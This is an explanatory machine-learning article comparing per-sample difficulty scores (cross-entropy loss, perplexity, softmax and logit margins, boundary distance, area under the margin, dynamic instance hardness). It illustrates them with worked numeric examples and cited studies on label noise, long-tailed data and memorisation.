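# Loss, margin, gradient norm and softmax entropy as measures of how hard a training sample is to learn

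## Logits, softmax outputs and the idea of a hard sample

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph, or "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Most classifiers today are neural networks that learn from labelled samples, and they learn some samples faster than others. They classify some samples correctly after a few minutes of training and continue to do so. For other samples, their predictions switch between correct and incorrect for a long time, and they never learn to classify a few correctly.

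Several numbers that can be computed for each sample while a network trains are related to how hard the sample is to learn. The best known are the loss (the error that training reduces), the margin (how far the correct class scores above its nearest rival), the norm of the loss gradient (how strongly the sample pushes the network to change) and the entropy of the output (how evenly the prediction spreads over the classes). Any such number is called a training characteristic, and one used to rank samples from easy to hard is called a difficulty score. Researchers use the ranking to drop samples, give some of them more weight, or send suspicious ones to a person who checks the label. These numbers are not interchangeable, even though nearly all of them are computed from the same few network outputs.

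### From an input to a set of probabilities

The early layers of a network turn an input into a feature vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. The last layer turns the feature vector into raw class scores, one per class. These are the logits, written u, and they can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function converts them into probabilities. With K classes, the probability of class j is

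p_j = exp(u_j) / (exp(u_1) + exp(u_2) + … + exp(u_K))

The vector p is the softmax output. Its entries are positive and sum to 1, and the class with the largest entry is the network's prediction.

Suppose a three-class network gives a sample the logits (2.197, 2.303, 0). The exponentials are 9, 10 and 1, which sum to 20, so the softmax output p is (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) and the network predicts class 2. Only the differences between logits affect p. Adding 5 to all three would multiply every exponential by the same factor and leave p unchanged. Doubling the logits changes p to roughly (0.445, 0.549, 0.005), a more confident prediction of the same class.

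The label is represented as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the position of the labelled class and 0 everywhere else. With three classes, the label for class 1 is (1, 0, 0). Training compares this vector with p, usually through the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of p_y, the probability of the labelled class.

The table shows how the scores can rank samples differently, using four outputs of a three-class network for samples labelled class 1. The logits for each sample are shifted so that the lowest is 0, which doesn't change the softmax outputs because they depend only on differences between logits.

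| Sample | Logits | Softmax output | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2.890, 0, 0) | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | class 1: right and confident |
| B | (2.197, 2.303, 0) | (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) | class 2: wrong by a little |
| C | (0.288, 0, 0) | (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | class 1: right, but barely |
| D | (0.693, 4.575, 0) | (0.02, 0.97, 0.01) | class 2: wrong and confident |

A looks easy, and D looks hard, provided its label is correct. The model gives the labelled class a higher probability in B (0.45) than in C (0.40), but its prediction is wrong for B and right for C. Which of the two is harder therefore depends on whether we judge difficulty by the labelled class's probability or by whether the prediction is correct.

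Training changes these outputs in small steps. Each step computes the logits and losses of a small batch of samples, then shifts the network's weights in the direction that lowers the batch's average loss. For a sample in the batch, this usually raises the labelled class's logit relative to the others. But all samples share the same weights, so a step also moves the logits of samples outside the batch, sometimes in a direction that raises their loss. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, batches of 128 make 391 steps per epoch, and runs of 200 epochs are common. A sample therefore has a long series of softmax outputs, and a difficulty score has to come from one point in that series or from some average over it.

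The same change in a logit also affects p_y more in some samples than in others. Raising the label's logit by 0.5 increases p_y from 0.45 to 0.57 in sample B, which corrects a wrong prediction, but only from 0.02 to 0.03 in sample D.

### What counts as a hard sample

Loosely, a hard sample is one that a model is slow to learn or gets wrong, but researchers don't agree on a precise definition. Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, call hardness "a vague and ill-defined term in the literature" and say that methods which seem to tackle the same problem measure different aspects of it. Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, a survey of how developers choose and treat the training data of large language models, still finds no rigorous definition that everyone accepts. Formal proposals exist, including a definition based on generalization error in *Exploring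 the Learning Difficulty of Data Theory and Measure* (2022).

Definitions of a hard sample differ partly because subfields use hard samples for different purposes. *Investigating the Impact of Hard Samples on Accuracy Reveals In-class Data Imbalance* (Pukowski and Lu, 2024) describes several definitions. For support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, hard samples lie close to the decision boundary. In active learning, where an algorithm picks which samples people should label next, they are both highly uncertain and representative. In hard negative mining, they are negatives that the classifier mistakes for positives, and the loss helps to find them. Roughly, B in the table would count as hard for support vector machines, C in active learning and D in hard negative mining, and each choice is reasonable for its purpose.

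Pukowski and Lu wanted a more objective measure, rooted in the data. They used "stragglers", an idea from earlier work on two-class problems. Early in training, the cloud of points that represents a class inside the network contracts, then starts to spread again. Stragglers are the samples that the network misclassifies at that turning point. With an ensemble of 100 small networks per dataset, Pukowski and Lu found one straggler for every 13 other samples on MNIST (handwritten digits) and one for every 6 on two similar datasets. The earlier work found much the same stragglers under different models and training settings, which is decent evidence that something in the data matters and supports calling the measure objective. However, the definition still depends on a network, a training run and a moment in that run, and a few classes showed no clear turning point.

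Another response is to average several established scores after rescaling each to run from 0 to 1, as *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) does in its study of where vision networks break down on scientific images. The reason given is that any one score might reflect membership in some subgroup of the data rather than hardness. Averaging guards against this, but the resulting number has no clear meaning of its own, since a sample can land in the middle by being moderately hard on every score or by being very hard on half of them and easy on the rest.

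Wu's survey draws a cleaner distinction between complexity and difficulty. Complexity is a fixed property of the sample, such as its length, the number of reasoning steps it takes or the depth of its grammar. Difficulty changes with the model's ability and is measured by loss, accuracy or perplexity (how badly a language model predicts a text). Because complexity is easy to measure, Wu uses it in practice as a proxy for difficulty.

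Evidence from 2026 suggests that text complexity is often a poor substitute for training-based measures of difficulty. In *Four Quadrants of Difficulty*, Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage (2026) fine-tuned three language models on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. They recorded loss, confidence and correctness for 3,647 samples at twelve points during training, over ten random seeds. These measures had close to zero correlation with sentence length, word rarity, grammatical depth, readability and similar features. All the features together explained less than 10% of the variance in any of the training-based measures. Disagreement among the human annotators, however, correlated with loss and confidence. SNLI is only one dataset, and many of its sentences are short photo captions, which limits how much their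 complexity can vary.

In the second case, from *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), annotators labelled 406 questions on Indian financial regulation as easy, medium or hard by the number of reasoning steps each required. If the labels tracked difficulty, accuracy should fall from easy to medium to hard. It did so for three of twelve language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy fell from 83.1% to 68.8%. The other nine showed no steady decline.

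A sample's difficulty score also depends on the model used to compute it. *Belief-Trajectory Energy* (2026) introduces a score for how much a language model's prediction shifts on the way to an answer. Its average correlation with difficulty levels was 0.52 when computed with Llama, 0.43 with the strongest model tested and 0.27 with the weakest. The suggested explanation is that a weak model may fail to tell easy inputs from hard ones, while a very strong one may handle both so easily that the differences shrink.

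A sample's difficulty also depends on when it is measured. *Disentangling Curriculum Learning in NLP* (Toborek, Seiffarth and colleagues, 2026) reviews 107 strategies for curriculum learning, the practice of training on easy samples first. Some strategies compute each sample's difficulty only once. Others recompute it from the current state of the model, which makes results harder to interpret. If the average difficulty of the training samples rises from one stage to the next, the schedule may have moved on to harder samples, the model may have changed, or both.

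### Wrong labels, long tails and rankings

Sample D may simply have the wrong label. Wrong labels in training data are called label noise. In experiments, researchers usually add it on purpose, switching labels either to a random class (uniform noise) or to a similar one (flip noise), as when a car is labeled a truck. Wu and Yao (2023), in *Data Optimization in Deep Learning*, point out that the usual measures of difficulty closely resemble the usual measures of label noise. This is a problem for anyone who wants to train more on hard samples, because the hardest ones may be mislabeled.

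A long-tailed training set has a few classes, the head, with most of the samples and many classes, the tail, with few. ImageNet-LT, a standard test case with 1,000 image classes, has 1,280 images in its largest class and 5 in its smallest. *Adaptive Logit Adjustment Loss for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that a network trained on ImageNet-LT in the ordinary way reached 64.0% accuracy on classes with more than 100 images and 5.8% on classes with 20 or fewer.

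Researchers often use Spearman's rank correlation to check whether two difficulty scores agree. It ranks the samples by each score and correlates the two rankings. The result is 1 when the orders match, near 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Because only the order counts, it can compare a loss, which has no upper limit, with a margin between −1 and 1. For example, if two scores rank four samples the same way except for swapping the middle two, the rank correlation is 0.8.

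### Ten training characteristics

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Causal Logit Perturbation* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) feeds ten such numbers to a small network that adjusts each sample's logits. The paper uses quantities that earlier work had found informative about training and that take little compute. Its list is a good overview of the available measures. In the table, y is the labelled class, N the number of training samples, N_y the number in class y, W_y the last layer's weights for class y, and θ_y the angle between W_y and the sample's feature vector.

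| | Characteristic | Formula | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loss | −ln p_y | the sample |
| 2 | Softmax margin | p_y minus the largest other probability | the sample |
| 3 | Norm of the logit gradient | length of p minus the one-hot label | the sample |
| 4 | Cosine between feature and class weight | cos θ_y | the sample |
| 5 | Softmax entropy | −Σ p_j log p_j | the sample |
| 6 | Class proportion | N_y / N | its class |
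| 7 | Average class loss | mean loss over class y | its class |
| 8 | Norm of the class weights | ‖W_y‖² | its class |
| 9 | Relative loss | loss minus the average loss of class y | the sample against its class |
| 10 | Relative margin | softmax margin minus the average margin of class y | the sample against its class |

An earlier paper, *Combining Adversaries with Anti-adversaries in Training* (Zhou, Yang and Wu, 2023), used six of these measures: loss, margin, gradient norm, entropy, class proportion and average class loss. The cosine, the weight norm and the two relative measures came later.

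The logit of the labelled class is the dot product of its weight vector W_y with the feature vector h, plus a constant. That dot product equals ‖W_y‖ · ‖h‖ · cos θ_y, so dropping the constant and scaling both vectors to length 1 leaves only the cosine, which lies between −1 and 1. W_y is often treated as the centre of its class, so a small angle means that the sample is near the centre and easy. Zhao and colleagues preferred the cosine because ordinary logits have no known range. They turned it into a difficulty factor, (1 − cos θ_y)/2, which runs from 0 for a perfectly aligned sample to 1 for one that points the opposite way. They found that the logit worked better for this than the softmax probability, which they attributed partly to softmax exaggerating differences. However, the cosine ignores the other classes, so a sample with a cosine of 0.6 to its own class looks fairly easy even if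 its cosine to a rival class is 0.7.

The class-level characteristics are the same for every sample in a class, so they can't separate two samples that share a label. Class proportion stays fixed during training, while the average class loss and the weight norm change. The weight norm scales the logit because it multiplies the cosine. With a feature vector of length 5 and a cosine of 0.3, class weights of length 2 give a logit of 3.0, and class weights of length 1 give 1.5. *Long-Tailed Recognition via Weight Balancing* (Alshammari, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that in ordinary training on long-tailed data the norms grow much faster for common classes, which biases predictions towards them. Its training method, which keeps the norms small and balanced, raised accuracy from 38.38% to 53.35% on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

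Class proportion is not a reliable measure of difficulty, because rare classes can be easy to learn and common ones hard. Zhao and colleagues found an example of each in ImageNet-LT. "Black Swan" is a tail class, but its black feathers and red beak are hard to confuse with anything else, and ordinary training reached an accuracy of 0.80 on it. "Appenzeller", a Swiss dog breed, is a head class that looks a lot like another Swiss breed in the dataset, and accuracy was 0.47. A method that gives rare classes extra margin, based only on class size, raised accuracy on Black Swan to 0.84 but lowered it on Appenzeller to 0.18.

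## Loss and the probability of the true class

For a sample with one-hot label vector t, the cross-entropy loss in full is

loss = −(t_1 ln p_1 + t_2 ln p_2 + … + t_K ln p_K)

With a one-hot label, the cross-entropy loss reduces to −ln p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives the labelled class. The loss does not depend on how the network spreads the remaining probability over the other classes. Sample B, whose label is the first class, has output (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) and a loss of 0.799. An output of (0.45, 0.28, 0.27) would have the same loss, although the prediction would then be correct.

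| Sample | p_y | Loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.105 | right |
| B | 0.45 | 0.799 | wrong |
| C | 0.40 | 0.916 | right |
| D | 0.02 | 3.912 | wrong |

By this score C is harder than B.

Written in logits, the loss is ln(1 + Σ exp(u_j − u_y)), where the sum runs over all classes except y. The loss has no upper limit because u_j − u_y can be arbitrarily large. When one wrong class has a much higher logit than every other class, the loss is roughly the gap between that logit and u_y. For D, the gap is 4.575 − 0.693 = 3.882 and the loss is 3.912. A gap of 10 would give a loss of about 10. When the network is right and confident, the loss is close to 1 − p_y (0.105 against 0.10 for A).

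Confident errors can therefore dominate the average loss. In a batch of these four samples, D contributes 68% of the total loss. This helps training if D is a rare kind of photograph that the network has not yet learned, but harms it if D is mislabeled.

The loss is the default difficulty score mainly because training already computes it for every sample in the batch before updating the weights. *Dynamic Loss-Based Sample Reweighting for Improved Large Language Model Pretraining* (Sow, Woisetschläger et al., 2025) describes a weighting scheme based on the loss that adds almost no computation. However, only the current batch's losses are up to date. By the end of an epoch on CIFAR-10, the losses from the first batch are 390 steps old, and updating them for the whole training set requires a separate pass over all 50,000 images.

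### One moment, or an average over training

A loss recorded at one moment is also noisy. In *Curriculum Learning by Dynamic Instance Hardness*, Zhou, Wang and Bilmes (2020) compared the raw and smoothed losses of 50 random CIFAR-10 photographs and found the raw losses too unstable to reflect learning progress. A sample's loss can change dramatically between consecutive epochs, which they attribute to the randomness of training and the irregular shape of the loss function. Selecting the highest-loss samples afresh each epoch will therefore produce a rather different set each time.

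The simplest remedy is to average each sample's loss over the whole run. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025) use the total in *Towards Memorization Estimation* and call it cumulative sample loss. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses the mean over epochs instead, which ranks samples in the same order.

A sample's average loss over training mostly measures how long the network takes to learn it. Ravikumar and colleagues plot the losses of easy and hard peacock photographs from ImageNet. The easy one's loss drops quickly and stays low, while the hard one's stays high for much longer before it drops. As a rough example, suppose a sample's loss stays at 4.6 (the loss of an even guess over 100 classes) until the network learns it, then falls to about 0. In a run of 200 epochs, a sample learned at epoch 20 averages 0.46 and one learned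 at epoch 100 averages 2.3. The first epoch with a correct prediction is a less reliable measure, though it seems more direct, because a network can learn a sample in one epoch and forget it in the next.

Ravikumar and colleagues also connect cumulative loss to memorization, meaning how much more likely a network is to classify a sample correctly when the sample is in its training set than when it isn't. Measuring memorization directly requires training many networks with samples left out, which takes about 10,000 times as much computation as calculating cumulative loss. Ravikumar and colleagues prove, under common assumptions about training, that the average cumulative loss of a group of samples puts an upper limit on the group's average learning time and memorization. The limit applies to group averages, so a single sample with a high cumulative loss isn't necessarily memorized.

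*Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) averages p_y itself over epochs, and calls the mean the sample's confidence and the standard deviation its variability. At any single moment, ranking by loss gives exactly the reverse of ranking by p_y, because −ln p_y falls whenever p_y rises, but rankings by their averages can disagree. Suppose one sample has p_y = 0.50 in both of two epochs, and another has 0.99 and then 0.02. The second has a slightly higher mean p_y (0.505), so it is easier by confidence, but its mean loss is 1.96 against 0.69, so it is much harder by loss. This happens because an epoch with very low p_y has far more weight in the mean loss. Confidence is fairly stable between runs. On WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, Swayamdipta and colleagues report an average correlation of at least 0.75 between runs with five random seeds.

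### Dynamic instance hardness

An average over the whole run is complete only when the run ends, too late to steer it. Zhou, Wang and Bilmes propose a running average instead, which they call dynamic instance hardness. Each time a sample comes up in training, its score r changes to

r_new = γ · a + (1 − γ) · r_old

Here a is the sample's latest hardness, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast old values fade. With γ = 0.1, if a sample has r = 0.50 and its latest loss is 3.9, r rises only to 0.84. The paper tries three choices for a: the loss, the size of the change in loss since the last step, and a "prediction flip", which is 1 if the prediction has just switched between right and wrong and 0 otherwise. If γ shrinks as 1/(t+1), where t counts the steps so far, r is the plain average of all the values of a.

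Zhou, Wang and Bilmes tested how early the score settles by training a large image network on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs. At epochs 10, 40 and 210 they used the flip version to split the 50,000 photographs into the 10,000 hardest, the 10,000 easiest and the rest. The split made at epoch 10 did not predict later behaviour, but the one made at epoch 40, 13% of the way through training, still held at epoch 210. Losses in the easy group had stayed small, while losses in the hard group kept swinging, rising and falling with the learning rate (the size of the training steps).

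They then repeated the run with another random seed. The overlap between the two hardest groups, the overlap between the two easiest groups and Kendall's rank correlation between the two sets of scores all quickly rose above 0.6. Chance would give an overlap of 0.2. A Kendall correlation of 0.6 means that the two runs order about 80% of pairs of samples the same way. That is good enough for picking out a large group of hard samples, but I wouldn't rely on the exact rank of any one of them.

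### Why the final loss stops ranking samples

For many networks, the end of training is the worst time to judge a sample's difficulty by its loss. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, observe that large models "effectively have zero training loss" by then, so other scores are needed to tell samples apart.

Neural networks with far more weights than training samples can fit almost anything. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) cites a 2017 result by Zhang and co-workers that large networks reach zero training error even on randomly assigned labels, though more slowly than on correct ones.

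Training also closes the gaps between samples. Each sample pushes up the logit of its labelled class in proportion to 1 − p_y, which is 0.98 for D and 0.10 for A, so hard samples have the largest effect until their p_y catches up. Once one sample has reached p_y = 0.999 and another 0.997, their losses are 0.001 and 0.003. They can still be ranked, but a difference that small may only reflect which of the two was in a recent batch. A mislabelled photograph that the network has memorized can end up with the same tiny loss as an ordinary one.

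Those two photographs differ in how long they took to learn, which only the loss history shows. This is why the cumulative loss tracks memorization on CIFAR-100 far better than the final loss does. The final loss has this problem only in networks that fit nearly all their training data. A small network, or one that sees each sample only once, ends training with larger losses that can still be used to rank samples.

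### Tokens, documents and perplexity

During pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, a large language model typically processes each sample only once because the datasets are so big, as Sow and colleagues point out. An image classifier, by contrast, may train on each photograph hundreds of times. The language model therefore has no loss history to average, and storing one for every document would take too much space anyway. The usual score is the sample's loss when the model processes it.

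A language model predicts a text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Each prediction is a classification in which the classes are all the tokens in the vocabulary and the label is the token that actually comes next. The loss of token x_i is −ln P(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1)). Adding up these losses gives minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole text. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens N gives the average loss, and perplexity is its exponential:

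perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln P(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1)))

Suppose the four values of p_y in the table came from the four tokens of a short text. The losses add up to 5.732, the average is 1.433 and the perplexity is 4.19. A model choosing evenly among 4.19 options at every step would have the same perplexity. Without D the perplexity would be 1.83, so this single token more than doubles it.

### What the average hides

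Two texts with an average loss of 2.0 per token have the same perplexity even if one has 50 tokens and the other 2,000, though their total losses are 100 and 4,000. Short texts are at a disadvantage in perplexity because their tokens have little context before them. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) shows this on a handful of generated passages. A passage of repetitions and one with very simple wording had the lowest perplexities, while a well-formed passage that used the word "carrot" in an odd place had the highest. One proposed correction, LongPPL, gives more weight to tokens that come after a long context, but *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) found no gain from it on fairly short reasoning texts.

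A document's average loss also mixes tokens that behave differently. In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) continued training a small language model on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text and tracked the loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens. The loss stayed low for 51% of these tokens, fell markedly for 26% and rose for 12%. It stayed high for the other 11%, probably because nothing in the preceding text makes them predictable. A document's average could therefore be higher because it contains more tokens that the model is about to learn, or more that it will never learn. Lin and colleagues try to separate the two kinds by comparing each token's loss with a reference model's loss on the same token.

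Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, worked at a much larger scale, with over 110 training runs on up to 300 billion tokens. The average loss falls smoothly, but a typical token's loss sits on a plateau, drops sharply over a short stretch of training and settles on a lower plateau. They fit an S-shaped curve to each token's loss and call the centre of the drop the token's learning time. The same token's loss dropped at much the same time in independent runs, which suggests that the timing depends more on the text than on chance. The average is smooth because it combines many such drops at different times, with many early in training and progressively fewer later.

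A token's loss at one checkpoint mostly shows whether the model has learned the token yet. Two tokens can have the same high loss even though the model is about to learn one and will never learn the other. Learning time is in principle a better difficulty score, but measuring it requires a series of checkpoints.

A low perplexity doesn't guarantee correct predictions. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that, under certain technical conditions, if a Transformer language model predicts at least one sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence that has very low perplexity but that the model gets wrong. For example, if 999 tokens each have a probability of 0.999 and one crucial token, such as the answer to a sum, has a probability of 0.01, the perplexity is still only about 1.006.

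Finally, a change of domain raises perplexity whether or not the content is harder. *OPT-Engine* (2026), a benchmark of optimization problems stated in words, uses perplexity to grade the complexity of each statement, and attributes high values to jargon, nested constraints and unusual phrasing. Nested constraints may well make a problem harder to solve, but jargon may only make it less like the text the model trained on.

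### Loss and perplexity as difficulty signals today

Perplexity is still a standard way to choose fine-tuning data, the smaller set of samples used to adapt a trained model to particular tasks. *PPL-Factory* (2026) scores candidates with the pretrained model before fine-tuning and treats high-loss samples as hard to learn but rich in new information. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) tests perplexity as one of several difficulty scores and keeps the highest-scoring share of the data, though according to its subtitle, coverage matters more than difficulty.

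*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) defines instruction-following difficulty as the perplexity of a response given its instruction, divided by the perplexity of the same response without the instruction. If the instruction lowers the perplexity from 10 to 4, the ratio is 0.4. If it only lowers it to 9, the ratio is 0.9 and the sample counts as harder. The division should remove some of the effect of odd vocabulary, since a rare technical term raises both perplexities. It can't remove the effect of a bad response, because an answer unrelated to its instruction will also score close to 1.

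The same ambiguity affects plain perplexity. Wu also lists it as a measure of quality, where a high value is a sign of noise. One developer may therefore discard documents that another selects as usefully hard. Wu warns that removing all high-perplexity text can also remove rare linguistic patterns and specialist knowledge. Wu also cautions that perplexity is only a proxy for difficulty, because it may reflect domain shift or quirks of the model used to compute it, and may not fully capture how hard a text is to reason about.

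## Margin

Unlike the loss, the margin compares the labelled class with the highest-scoring other class. The softmax margin is p_y minus the largest probability among the other classes, so it lies between −1 and 1. The logit margin is the same difference between logits, and it is unbounded. Both are negative when the network misclassifies the sample.

| Sample | Softmax margin | Logit margin | Loss |
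|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 2.89 | 0.105 |
| B | −0.05 | −0.11 | 0.799 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.916 |
| D | −0.95 | −3.88 | 3.912 |

Both margins rank the samples A, C, B, D from easy to hard. The loss ranks B as easier than C because it does not depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the rival classes. B's rival has a probability of 0.50, while C's rivals have 0.30 each.

### Same sign, different order

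Write p_r for the strongest rival's probability and m for the logit margin. In the ratio p_y / p_r the softmax denominators cancel, which leaves exp(m). The logit margin is therefore the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, and the softmax margin is a difference between the same two probabilities. Some algebra connects them:

softmax margin = (p_y + p_r) · (exp(m) − 1) / (exp(m) + 1)

The first factor is always positive, and the second has the same sign as m, so the two margins always have the same sign, which shows whether the prediction is right. With two classes the first factor is 1, and both margins rank samples identically. With more classes the first factor shrinks as the remaining classes take up more probability, so the rankings can differ. A sample E with output (0.55, 0.44, 0.01) has a softmax margin of 0.11, slightly above C's 0.10, but a logit margin of 0.22, below C's 0.29.

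The softmax ranking also depends on the overall scale of the logits. If we multiply every logit by 5, the predictions and the order of the logit margins stay the same, but the softmax margins become 0.52 for C and 0.51 for E, so C now ranks as easier than E. Among very confident predictions, the softmax margin barely varies. In a two-class problem, logit margins of 7 and 14 correspond to softmax margins of 0.998 and 0.999998.

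Papers don't always distinguish between logit margins and probability margins. *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* (Holtz, Weng and Mishne, 2022) introduces the margin as a difference between logits and then defines it with probabilities. Comparing margins across papers therefore requires checking each paper's formula.

### The distance to the decision boundary

The softmax margin and the logit margin are differences between a network's outputs, although many descriptions suggest they are distances. Zhou and colleagues, whose ten training characteristics include the softmax margin, write that it generally measures how far a sample is from the classification boundary. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) defines distance more carefully. The decision boundary of class y is the set of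 inputs where the logit margin is zero, and a photograph's distance to it is the size of the smallest change to its pixels that brings that margin to zero. A larger logit margin need not mean a larger distance.

The distance has a direct practical meaning. If a photograph is a distance γ from the boundary, no change smaller than γ can alter the prediction. Unfortunately, computing it exactly is intractable for deep networks, because the boundary is a complicated curved surface. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, approximate it by treating the logits as linear near the sample. Let g be the gradient, with respect to the input, of the gap u_y − u_j between the labelled class and a rival j. A small change δ to the input changes the gap by about g · δ. The shortest change that closes the gap points straight against g, so

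distance ≈ (u_y − u_j) / ‖g‖

The length of g measures how fast the gap changes locally as the input moves. The formula is exact for a linear classifier.

If the slope is 5.78 at sample A and 0.29 at sample C, then A is 0.5 from the boundary and C is 1.0 from it, even though A's logit margin is ten times as large. The runner-up class, which has the second-highest logit, also may not be the nearest class in input space. A class with a logit gap of 1.0 and a slope of 2 is 0.5 away, while one with a gap of 1.5 and a slope of 5 is 0.3 away. Holtz and colleagues saw something like this on CIFAR-10. When they altered images to cause errors, a significant number of the new predictions were not the runner-up class. This happened more often in networks trained to resist such changes.

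The linear formula is accurate only when the linear approximation is. *Neural Expansion* (2026) derives a lower bound that includes the approximation error. In any direction, the distance to the boundary is at least the logit margin minus this error, divided by the sum of the two logits' absolute slopes in that direction. With a logit margin of 2.89, an error of at most 0.89 and absolute slopes that sum to 4, the boundary is at least 0.5 away. The bound is uninformative if the error could be larger than the margin.

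### What to normalise

Even without the curvature problem, a raw margin has no fixed unit. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) illustrates this by multiplying the last layer's weights by a constant, which multiplies every logit margin by the same constant but changes no predictions. This doesn't affect the ranking of samples within one network at one epoch, because all samples share the constant. It matters when we compare epochs or networks, since weights tend to grow during training. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017) reports that the distribution of margins settles during training while the weights keep growing, provided the margins are first divided by a measure based on the network's Lipschitz constant, the most the output can change per unit of change in the input.

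A Lipschitz constant also makes it possible to calculate from the softmax margin how far an input can move without changing a correct prediction. If no probability changes by more than L per unit of distance in input space, the prediction stays correct for any move shorter than the softmax margin divided by 2L. For sample A with L = 1, that is 0.425. The distance at which the prediction flips is often much larger, because L reflects the steepest point in the whole input space and the network may be flatter near A.

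The logits are linear in the feature vector h, so the distance to the boundary in feature space is exactly the logit gap divided by ‖W_y − W_j‖, the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. If the constants added to the logits are left out, the gap is also proportional to the length of h, so a photograph whose feature vector points the same way as another's but is twice as long has twice the logit margin. Dividing the margin by ‖h‖ removes this effect.

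Distances measured at hidden layers need their own correction. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, note that in a network with ReLU units, which turn negative values into zero, multiplying one layer's weights by a constant c and dividing the next layer's by c leaves every prediction unchanged but multiplies distances at the first of these layers by c. They correct for this by summing the variances of the layer's features over the training set and dividing each distance by the square root of the sum. The square root is necessary because scaling the features by c scales their variance by c². *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) describes the same correction as division by the total variance itself, which would not cancel the factor, and considers it only a partial fix.

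Normalised margins can reflect differences in test accuracy that the final training loss doesn't. Jiang and colleagues compared three networks trained on CIFAR-10, all with training accuracy near 100% and training loss near zero. Their test accuracies were 55.2%, 70.6% and 85.1%, and the more accurate networks tended to have larger normalised margins. Because this comparison is between whole networks, it doesn't establish that the normalised margin ranks individual samples well.

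### The area under the margin

A margin from a single epoch is noisy, much like a single loss. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, therefore average it over training:

AUM = (M_1 + M_2 + … + M_T) / T

Here M_t is the sample's margin at epoch t and T is the number of epochs. The original definition uses the logit margin. A high AUM means the labelled class scored well above the other classes for most of training.

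The method was designed to find wrong labels and relies on a conflict between updates. If a photograph of a bird is labelled as a dog, training on it raises its "dog" logit, while training on correctly labelled birds raises its "bird" logit. Pleiss and colleagues plotted the logits for three groups of 50 CIFAR-10 photographs, in a training set where 40% of the labels were wrong. Easy dogs had a large positive AUM and hard dogs a smaller positive one. For birds labelled as dogs, the "bird" logit stayed well above the "dog" logit for most of training, so their AUM was very negative. On CIFAR-100, however, with the same share of wrong labels, up to 40% of the correctly labelled samples also had a negative AUM, so zero is not a general dividing line between correct and wrong labels.

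Averaging the margin over epochs makes the ranking of samples far more stable. Across image networks of different depths and designs, Pleiss and colleagues found a rank correlation of roughly 0.75 for the margin at a single epoch, 0.75 for the training loss, and over 0.98 for AUM. All of these networks were convolutional, and the many wrong labels probably made it easier for them to agree, so AUM's correlation may be lower on a clean dataset or between very different models.

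Later papers often compute AUM from probabilities. Kwok and colleagues describe it as an average difference between softmax probabilities and credit Pleiss and colleagues for it. Lefort, Charlier and colleagues (2022), in *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin*, use probabilities deliberately, to reduce problems with the scale of the logits. They also subtract the second-largest probability overall instead of the largest among the other classes. This makes no difference for A and C. For B and D, the labelled class is in second place, so both score exactly 0 and the score doesn't distinguish a near miss from a confident error.

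### A sample that the network memorises

The choice between logits and probabilities can change the verdict on a sample, as can the length of training. Suppose a network trains for 300 epochs, and a mislabelled photograph has a logit margin of −3 for the first 180. Then the network memorises it, and the margin is +6 for the remaining 120. Compare it with a correctly labelled but difficult photograph whose margin is +0.5 throughout. If only two classes matter for each, their scores are:

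| Score | Mislabelled | Difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Logit margin at the last epoch | 6.0 | 0.5 |
| AUM from logits, 300 epochs | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| AUM from probabilities, 300 epochs | −0.15 | 0.24 |
| AUM from logits, first 150 epochs | −3.0 | 0.5 |

At the last epoch, the mislabelled photograph looks much easier than the difficult one. Averaging the logit margin over the whole run still ranks the mislabelled photograph as slightly easier, because the large margins after memorisation outweigh 180 epochs of errors. Averaging the probability margin ranks the two correctly here, because it limits how much any one epoch can contribute.

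Pleiss and colleagues compute the area under the margin (AUM) from logits, and only up to the first drop in the learning rate, which is epoch 150 of 300 in their CIFAR runs. They stop there because networks memorise many difficult samples after that point. They also cut the batch size from 256 to 64, because noisier updates reduce memorisation. An AUM averaged over a full run is therefore a different score from the one they tested, even though the formula is the same.

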